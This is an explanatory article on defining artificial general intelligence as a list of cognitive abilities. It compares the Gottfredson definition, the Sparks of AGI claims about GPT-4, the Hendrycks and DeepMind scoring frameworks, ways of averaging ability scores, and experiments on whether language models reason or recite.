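# Artificial general intelligence as a list of abilities: reasoning, planning, abstraction, comprehension and learning, and which of them large models have

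## The list of abilities and the claim that large models nearly meet it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Definitions differ on how broad the machine's abilities must be and how well it must perform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, came up with the term again in 2001 or 2002, when Goertzel needed a book title. Goertzel then spread the term.

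One way to tell whether a machine has general intelligence is to list the separate abilities that make it up and check for each. The list that entered the debate about language models in 2023 came from psychology and was already almost thirty years old.

### A definition from 1994

In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, Gottfredson (1994) defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, "among other things", reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thinking, understanding complex ideas, quick learning and learning from experience. She added that it shows in "catching on" to one's surroundings and "figuring out" what to do, and that it is more than book learning or skill at taking tests.

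Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, drafted this as the first of 25 points in a statement for the Wall Street Journal. She wrote it within days, during a public quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, a book on IQ and American society. Much of the statement concerns IQ differences between groups, and it does not rule out a genetic contribution to the gaps between racial groups, an idea mainstream science now regards as discredited. She invited 131 academics to sign and gave them no chance to change the wording. Of the 100 who answered in time, 52 signed. Among the 48 who did not, 7 thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know enough to say, and several agreed with the content but disliked the format or feared for their positions. Four rejected the concept of general intelligence itself.

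The definition is one of 25 points in a statement signed by 52 researchers, not the result of a study. The words "among other things" leave its list of abilities open, and the list includes learning twice, once for speed and once for learning from experience. The definition also sets no threshold. Gottfredson didn't need one because she was writing about how people differ in IQ, but anyone who applies the list to a machine has to decide how much planning or abstraction it needs to count as intelligent.

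### How a language model is trained and used

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. A procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually follows more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text and then train the network further to follow instructions. To produce an answer, the finished model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

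Researchers still dispute why training a model to predict the next word should produce anything like general ability. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks this prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine-learning group at Microsoft, described a small experiment supporting a similar view in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). A network trained only on systems of linear equations with three variables could not handle four or five variables, but one trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia could. Bubeck explained that varied data forces a network to find components it can reuse, though he called the larger claim, that intelligence was the only structure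 able to unify GPT-4's training data, a hypothesis.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but the contents of its context window change. The context window is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time, such as the user's question, any documents and the conversation so far. A fact the user types can shape every later answer in the session, but it does not change the weights, and a new session starts without it.

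Since 2024 developers have also built reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a check scores the results, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to good results more likely. The leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, unlike GPT-4 in 2023.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is much less useful after contamination, which occurs when its tasks or near copies of them appear in the training data, because a model may then reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Most products also run the model inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A score obtained this way measures the model and harness together.

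### What the Microsoft team tested and claimed

In March 2023, the month OpenAI announced GPT-4, Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long account of their experiments with an early version of the model. The paper as first posted used Gottfredson's definition as its guide to what intelligence includes. Its definition of AGI, which Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quoted two months later, added a required level of ability. Under that definition, AGI means systems with "broad capabilities of intelligence", including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, all at or above the human level.

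The team mainly used tasks it had invented, and Bubeck gave three reasons for distrusting the usual benchmarks. First, outsiders did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on, so they could not rule out that the test questions were in its training data. Google's BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, includes a hidden code meant to reveal such leaks, and GPT-4 could produce the code. Bubeck concluded that the model had seen all of BIG-bench, but the code shows only that some of the files were in the training data. Second, the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4. Third, many of the abilities that interested the team, such as writing a good film review, cannot be scored against a single right answer.

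The researchers made up problems that they did not expect to find online. They asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it gave a plausible plan. Bubeck asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code, and its program drew a rough but recognisable animal with a horn and a tail. He took this as a sign that the model had the concept of a unicorn, since hardly anyone would have drawn one in TikZ before. The researchers also described a programming interface they had just invented, and GPT-4 used it correctly to solve a problem.

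GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck called it misleading to infer that Amazon could hire the model. Interviewers do not check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because nearly all human candidates will. A test designed for people can therefore omit an ability that nearly all people have and a model lacks, so the model's score will not reflect the gap.

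Schreiner's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article on the news site The Decoder, quotes the team's overall claim that GPT-4's results across mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology were "strikingly close to human-level performance", without special prompting. The team heavily qualified this claim, writing that progress towards AGI did not mean GPT-4 was perfect, came close to doing everything a person can do, or had its own goals, and that its pattern of strengths was "decidedly not human-like".

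Demonstrations like these can show that a behaviour occurs, but they are poor evidence of how often. The unicorn and the eggs are single cases that the experimenters chose, with no scoring rule and no comparison group of people. The case for novelty is also weaker than it first looks. Bubeck said that the team ran further experiments to confirm that GPT-4 had drawn the unicorn by itself, but he also said that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what the training data contained.

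Bubeck said that GPT-4 invented facts, produced no new knowledge such as a proof of an open theorem, and could not plan several steps ahead in arithmetic puzzles. He considered memory and learning the most important gaps and regarded them as closely related. A user who explained a new programming interface in one session had to explain it again in the next, because the only lasting way to teach the model was to retrain it. His interviewer, Ashley Llorens, had distinguished lower-case general intelligence, meaning broad competence, from upper-case AGI, the field's traditional goal. Bubeck agreed that GPT-4 had the first. With memory and learning added, he said, "I think it would qualify as uppercase AGI."

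### The argument in three steps

That remark comes close to a complete argument, which one can set out like this:

1. General intelligence consists of the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas and learn from experience.
2. Models of GPT-4's class show each of these abilities except learning from experience.
3. Therefore models of GPT-4's class are general intelligences, or one ability short of it.

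Step 1 treats the list as complete, though Gottfredson left it open, and step 2 rates GPT-4 more highly than Bubeck did, given what he said about planning. The "or" in step 3 hides a disagreement about how many of the abilities are required. If every one is necessary, a system with all but one of them is not a general intelligence, however well it does on the rest, whereas if most of them are enough, it already is.

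People disagree about whether current models have reached AGI. In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the models of that year had achieved its most important parts. In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from computer science and linguistics, went further in a Nature comment, calling current systems generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI has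 not yet arrived. In April he named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and these include the two problems Bubeck named in 2023.

### Four questions about meeting an item

Much of this disagreement turns on the word "show" in step 2, or "meet", or "have". Suppose a friend asks whether Maria can drive. A yes may mean that she can steer around an empty car park, that she has a licence, or that she drives an ambulance for a living. She may get home safely every night, or only on most nights. She may have practised nothing but the examiner's route. She may have had an instructor beside her with a second brake pedal. "Maria can drive" is compatible with all of this, and anyone about to lend her a car would want to know more. The same questions apply to a model and any ability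 on the list:

- At what level does it perform: any level at all, that of an ordinary adult, or that of an expert?
- How reliably does it succeed?
- Does it succeed on unfamiliar problems, or only on ones close to its training data?
- With what outside help does it succeed?

The Sparks definition requires human-level ability but doesn't specify which humans. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, sets the bar at most human experts, for most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. By that standard he judged a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to be "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The same model could meet Burnell's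 standard and fail the other two. How well a system performs is also separate from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

Reliability matters because one successful demonstration doesn't show that a system has a dependable skill. Bubeck observed that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems but also slip when adding two numbers. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. It would still be unfair to demand perfection. Chen and his co-authors reply to complaints about invented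 facts that people also misremember and say false things with confidence. One reader on Daily Nous answered that a human professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict. If the reader is right, human errors can be easier to deal with even when people and models make them equally often.

Of the four conditions, the requirement that problems be unfamiliar is the hardest to check, because a model's training data may already contain them (contamination). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that exams such as the bar exam cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one with flexible ability. A human candidate's good score is evidence of what else that person can do, but the same inference may fail for a machine. Newly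 invented material, like the Microsoft team's programming interface, is better evidence than any published exam, but it is only partly new, since an invented interface still resembles thousands of real ones.

Help from outside the model can change its score more than a new generation of models does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness that the organisers use for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will actually use. They concede that this has an awkward consequence, similar to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a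 calculator.

This choice especially affects the item that Bubeck found missing. A harness could save the explanation of the new programming interface as a note and load it into the context window the next morning. The model would then use the interface without anyone explaining it again, even though its weights had not changed.

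## How two published frameworks divide and score general intelligence

Two groups of researchers each divide general intelligence into ten abilities, though not the same ten, and their rules differ on whether a model's saved note counts as memory. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, switch off external tools when they test long-term memory and regard fetching stored documents as a workaround for missing memory, so the note would probably get no credit. Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time, by whatever mechanism, and would test it with its built-in tools, so the note could count. The two groups also disagree about whether to combine the results into a total.

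### CHC theory and factor analysis

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists worked out by applying factor analysis to correlations among test scores.

Suppose psychologists give a thousand people tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and visual patterns. For each pair of tests they compute the correlation, which is 0 when the scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. In practice almost all such correlations are positive, meaning that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Some pairs correlate more strongly than others, such as vocabulary with general knowledge, and number series with visual patterns.

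Factor analysis explains a table of correlations with a few unobserved quantities called factors. It models each person's score on a test as a weighted sum of that person's factors, plus a remainder specific to the test. A computer finds the weights that best reproduce the observed correlations. If vocabulary has a weight of 0.8 on one factor, general knowledge has a weight of 0.7 on the same factor, and the two tests share nothing else, the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between them. Two factors would probably be enough for these four tests. People name the factors after seeing which tests the calculation groups together, and might call these two "acquired knowledge" and "reasoning about new material".

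The two factors will usually correlate too, so the analyst can repeat the procedure on them to get a single, more general factor. CHC theory has the same structure on a larger scale. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes it as a hierarchy with a general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence because it draws on more than a century of factor analysis and nearly all the major individually administered intelligence tests now follow it. They also cite critics of the theory but don't discuss the criticisms.

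Factor analysis detects an ability only if people differ in it, because scores that are the same for everyone can't correlate with anything. The correlations may also not hold outside the population that produced them. Fluid reasoning strongly predicts how a person will do on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it may not do so for an AI system, so they give it no more weight than any other broad ability.

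### Ten abilities at ten points each

The 33 authors of *A Definition of AGI* include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop CHC theory, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Each of their ten abilities is worth 10% of the total, and they divide those ten points among narrower skills. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

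| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
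| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

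Vision and hearing account for ten of the thirty points between the models. GPT-4 scored zero on both, so it lost a fifth of the available marks regardless of how well it could think. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning account for another thirteen points.

Neither model earned a point for storing new memories. The rules for that ability require the tester to present material in one session and ask about it in another, after the system has gone through the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience. The material might be the hobbies of several fictional people, a cipher with a name, the plot of a 3,000-word story or a telephone number. A person would forget some of this, but few would forget all of it whenever a conversation ended, as these models do.

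Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than one fixed benchmark. For some tasks they name existing benchmarks and pass marks, and they tell testers to rephrase questions in case the originals were in the training data. They let anyone grade a system by hand and accept that different graders may reach different totals, so 57% is an expert estimate and is less repeatable than an automated test result. In August 2026 their project page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with no comparable total for the models of 2026.

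Full marks also require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, and very few people would earn them. A system must solve competition-level algebra and geometry problems, do multivariate calculus, and score in the top 10% of people on visual pattern puzzles. The paper acknowledges that 100% describes someone who has mastered every area it tests, which is a higher standard than a college degree.

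### Why GPT-4 gets zero for reasoning

The Microsoft team that tested GPT-4 in 2023 credited it with reasoning, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model no points for reasoning, mostly because the two groups used different pass marks.

| Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Worth | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Main pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2% | 0% | 2% | 86% on a benchmark of logic questions |
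| Induction | 4% | 0% | 2% | Top tenth of people on pattern puzzles; half marks for the top half |
| Theory of mind | 2% | 0% | 2% | Human-level scores on two benchmarks about what characters know and believe |
| Planning | 1% | 0% | 1% | 90% on each of two planning benchmarks |
| Adaptation | 1% | 0% | 0% | Fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test |

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong" after each attempt. The rule then changes without warning. The planning benchmarks include arranging a trip to several cities with limits on dates and flights, and stacking blocks in a given order.

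Most of the marks for reasoning are awarded only if a system reaches a threshold, so one that solved 89% of the planning problems would earn zero, the same as one that solved none. Half of the induction marks also require the system to see the puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues record GPT-4 as unable to perceive images, so it could not earn two of the ten points.

The Microsoft team asked whether GPT-4 could work out answers to unfamiliar problems such as the stacking puzzle, and a few successes are enough to show that it sometimes could. Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether it reached the level of a capable person across a whole set of problems, and found that it did not. Both findings can be true. But Hendrycks and colleagues go further than their scores allow when they call GPT-4's on-the-spot reasoning "negligible", because zero points means only that the model fell below the marks,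 and the score table does not show by how much.

Planning comes second on Gottfredson's list, right after reasoning, but within this ability it is worth one of the scheme's hundred points, as much as keeping a musical beat or moving a mouse pointer quickly. If GPT-5 lost all ability to plan, and nothing else changed, its total would fall from 57% to 56%. The authors weight the ten broad abilities equally because, they argue, nobody knows which matter most in an AI system, but they do not explain why planning should count a quarter as much as induction. Fourati lists the low weight on planning among the scheme's debatable choices.

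### DeepMind's ten faculties and the profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues published their framework five months later, in March 2026. They mention *A Definition of AGI* among the earlier attempts that, in their view, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. It has eight basic faculties:

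- perception, which covers taking in images, sound and text
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, which direct behaviour towards a goal

To these they add problem solving and social cognition, which they call composite because each combines several of the others.

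The paper presents the list as a hypothesis. It predicts that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten abilities will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do, and it says this prediction still needs empirical work. According to the paper, some aspects of human cognition will probably be irrelevant to machines, and machines will probably develop abilities that are not on the list.

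The other framework leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but recommends measuring it separately. Leaving it out would change GPT-5's standing considerably, since GPT-5 loses seven points for speed under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, its largest loss after memory storage.

The protocol has three steps. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty and vary in format and difficulty. Testers should keep them private so that no developer can train a model on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, the testers give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure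 is.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. The authors discuss a system that is above the human median in all ten faculties, which they think would perform well in many real settings. Few people would have such a profile. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 in 1,024 people would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities correlate positively, so the true share would be higher, but still a minority. A system could therefore fall short of this standard while being no more uneven in its abilities than an ordinary person.

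Even without a total, scores still have to be combined, because each percentile summarises many tasks. Executive functions, for example, include planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest either pooling the task scores or fitting a statistical model of the system's abilities. With a plain average, strong results on the other skills could hide poor planning, much as they do in a total.

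The paper contains no scores for real models, and its three illustrated profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks inadequate for scoring real models because many are public and because coverage of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition has large gaps. To fill the gaps, they opened a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. They offered $200,000 in prizes, took entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and promised results on 1 June.

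Some entries are public. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), a blog post by one entrant, describes a benchmark for the executive functions track. Such an entry supplies tasks, but a profile also needs independent checks and results from a large sample of people on the same tasks.

In November 2026 DeepMind released another benchmark on Kaggle, announced in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026). Its 544 prompts test how reliably models answer simple, everyday questions. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), it came with a three-week contest and $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong. The benchmark is a narrower test than a profile of ten faculties.

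### The same ability under different headings

Both frameworks have ten entries and both cover most of what Gottfredson named, but they arrange it differently:

| On Gottfredson's list | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, with puzzle-like "fluid reasoning" under problem solving |
| Planning | One point within on-the-spot reasoning | Part of executive functions |
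| Solving problems | No entry of its own; spread over reasoning and mathematics | A composite faculty |
| Thinking abstractly | No entry of its own; tested through induction puzzles | No entry of its own; part of forming concepts and of representing problems |
| Comprehending complex ideas | Mainly reading comprehension, within reading and writing | Mainly language comprehension, within perception |
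| Learning | Mainly long-term memory storage | A faculty of its own, separate from memory |

A "reasoning score" therefore means something different in each scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe) in reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues put planning under executive functions and theory of mind under social cognition. A model that reasoned well but planned badly would lose a point for reasoning only in the Hendrycks scheme.

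Abstraction is the hardest ability to find in the two frameworks. Hendrycks and colleagues treat their reasoning tests as a measure of it, especially the puzzles that require inferring the rule behind a pattern. Burnell and colleagues place it partly under learning, since forming a concept means picking out what several examples have in common, and partly under problem solving, since a solver has to represent a problem before tackling it. Neither framework would report a separate score for abstraction, so a reader could not tell from the headline scores whether a model has it.

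The frameworks also differ on learning. Hendrycks and colleagues base most of the learning score on what a model remembers in a new session, while Burnell and colleagues test learning separately from retention. A model that quickly learned a new game from instructions but forgot it by the next day would do well on Burnell and colleagues' learning tests and badly on their memory tests. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, it would score zero for memory storage.

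### From ten scores to one

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. They say a system with 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, and they recommend publishing the ten ability scores alongside the total. The total can mislead because it is an arithmetic mean, which lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. Fourati calls this property compensability.

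The geometric mean lets high scores make up for low ones much less than the arithmetic mean does. For ten abilities, it is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. As fractions of full marks, GPT-5's scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their arithmetic mean is 0.57, or 57%. Their geometric mean is 0%, because the score for memory storage is 0, which makes the product 0.

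If GPT-5 had half marks for memory storage and the same scores for everything else, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 62%. Its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 57%, because the product of the ten scores would be about 0.0036, and the tenth root of that is about 0.57.

Changing the weights makes much less difference than this. Dropping speed, vision and hearing and averaging the other seven abilities equally would give GPT-5 a score of 63% and GPT-4 a score of 34%. The larger question is whether strengths should make up for weaknesses at all.

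Fourati proposes to cover a range of answers to it. The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a family called generalised means, which depend on a number *p*. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ and any *p* other than 0, the formula is:

M(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. For a system with two abilities, scored at 0.9 and 0.1, the three means are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.18. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

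Fourati computes the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives the area under the curve divided by its width. The ability scores used for GPT-5 average 58%, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
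| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean (*p* = 0) is really 0%, but it comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero score with one millionth. This avoids dividing by zero when *p* is negative. Taking the tenth root then makes the tiny replacement large enough to affect the result noticeably. Replacing zeros with one hundredth would have given about 39%, and using one billionth would have given about 8%. The 16% therefore depends on a value chosen for numerical convenience, and that choice also affects the 24%.

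A single gap lowers the new measure sharply. By the same calculation, a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score about 38%, compared with 90% on the ordinary average. Fourati also models an imaginary successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a memory storage score of 30%. On GPT-5's published scores, that change would add three points to the ordinary average but raise the new measure from about 23% to about 54%.

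Fourati defends the stricter method by arguing that mental abilities depend on one another, so a failure in one holds back the rest. Part of the evidence is the positive manifold, the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others. But a correlation among people does not show that a machine needs one ability to use another, and GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage. A better, practical reason for the stricter method is that more skill at calculus cannot make up for an assistant forgetting everything each night during a project that lasts several months. The forgetting may not matter for a calculation that takes one afternoon.

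Fourati also notes that the lower figures are closer to scores on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% compares with roughly 10% to 18%, depending on the version of the model, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. GPT-4's 7% compares with about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. This is weak support because it involves only two models and two benchmarks, and the percentages measure different things. GPT-5's averaged score is also low mainly because it does poorly on memory storage, and ARC-AGI-2 does not test whether a system remembers anything the next day.

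A stricter mean is also more sensitive to how finely the list is divided. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, because its zero for adaptation is averaged with its scores on the other four parts. Fourati recalculated that figure from the same answers using geometric means and got 19% when the parts kept their weights and 5% when they counted equally. If the list of abilities is long enough, almost any system, and almost any person, will fail completely at something, and a true geometric mean will then give an overall score of zero.

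## Reasoning

Reasoning is the first ability on Gottfredson's list. Burnell and colleagues define it as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences. They list several kinds, including these three:

- **Deductive reasoning** draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. The museum insures all its paintings and this portrait is one of them, so the portrait is insured.
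- **Inductive reasoning** draws a general conclusion from particular cases, and the conclusion is only probable. The bus has been late every morning this month, so it usually runs late.
- **Abductive reasoning** finds the most likely explanation for what someone has observed. The kitchen floor is wet and the dishwasher has just finished, so the dishwasher is probably leaking.

Deduction is the easiest kind of reasoning to test, because a conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't. Mathematics is mostly deduction, which is one reason much of the evidence about reasoning in language models comes from it.

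### Results or process

Burnell and colleagues judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Yet in their entry on reasoning they add that "automatic pattern matching" would not typically count, which is a condition on how the system works. A pupil who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 gives the same answer as one who works it out by adding eights, but only the second has reasoned.

Unfamiliar questions can help show whether an answer was reasoned or remembered. A pupil who knows how to multiply can work out 17 × 8, but one who has only memorised the multiplication table can't. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, define logical reasoning as the process of using logical steps to reach a novel goal. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise limit on-the-spot reasoning to problems that learned habits alone can't solve. Requiring novelty makes test results evidence about the process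 used to reach them.

Saying that a model matches patterns doesn't settle whether it can reason, because some patterns are more general than others. Someone who has learned to carry a one whenever a column of digits reaches ten is also matching a pattern, and this pattern works for every sum. A sufficiently general pattern is hard to tell apart from a rule. Experiments can measure how well a model's method still works when the familiar details change, and three groups of researchers tried to do this between 2023 and 2024.

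### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks and changed one background assumption in each, but kept the method of solution the same. For example, in ordinary (base 10) addition you carry a one when a column reaches ten, while in base 9 you carry when it reaches nine. So 27 + 14 is 41 in base 10 and 42 in base 9, and anyone who understands carrying has to change only one number in the rule.

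A model might fail simply because it had misunderstood the new rule. The researchers therefore added an easier question to check this, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 got these results when they told it to think step by step:

| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
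| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Giving the coordinates of three objects | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |

GPT-4 nearly always understood the new rule but often failed to apply it. The best evidence that it relied on familiarity is how its addition scores varied by number base. Without the step-by-step instruction, it scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, but 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so there is plenty of text about them. A general method of addition should work as well in base 9 as in base 8.

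The results don't fit pure memorisation either. Random guessing would almost never produce the right two-digit sum, and GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the changed one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They had no human comparison group. They accept that people might also do worse on the changed tasks under time pressure, but expect them to succeed with enough time.

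Tests of newer models use different tasks, so they can't show whether the gap in base 9 has closed, but they do show where unfamiliar conditions still cause trouble. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of "what if" question about computer programs. The easier kind states a change and asks for the result, while the harder kind first requires the model to infer something hidden. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input and returned 10 when the input was 3. To find what it would have returned for 5, the model has to infer that the secret number is 7 and then add it to 5, which gives 12. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, answered nearly all of the easier questions correctly but less than half of the harder ones. The step they missed, inferring a hidden cause from its result, is a form of abduction.

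*A2RBench* (2026) measures how much accuracy falls when unfamiliar symbols replace familiar ones in abstract puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both less accurate with the unfamiliar symbols, but they solved fewer than a third of the puzzles overall, so the symbols were not their main problem.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model may learn a fact in one direction and be unable to state it in the other. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but a model may not be able to. They invented facts about fictitious celebrities, rephrased each one 30 times, and trained GPT-3 further on the sentences. When the sentences gave the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the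 model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time and the description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description from the name 50% of the time and the name from the description 0% of the time. Given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though the researchers counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This experiment is less conclusive than the first because the researchers couldn't check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model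 to avoid questions about private individuals.

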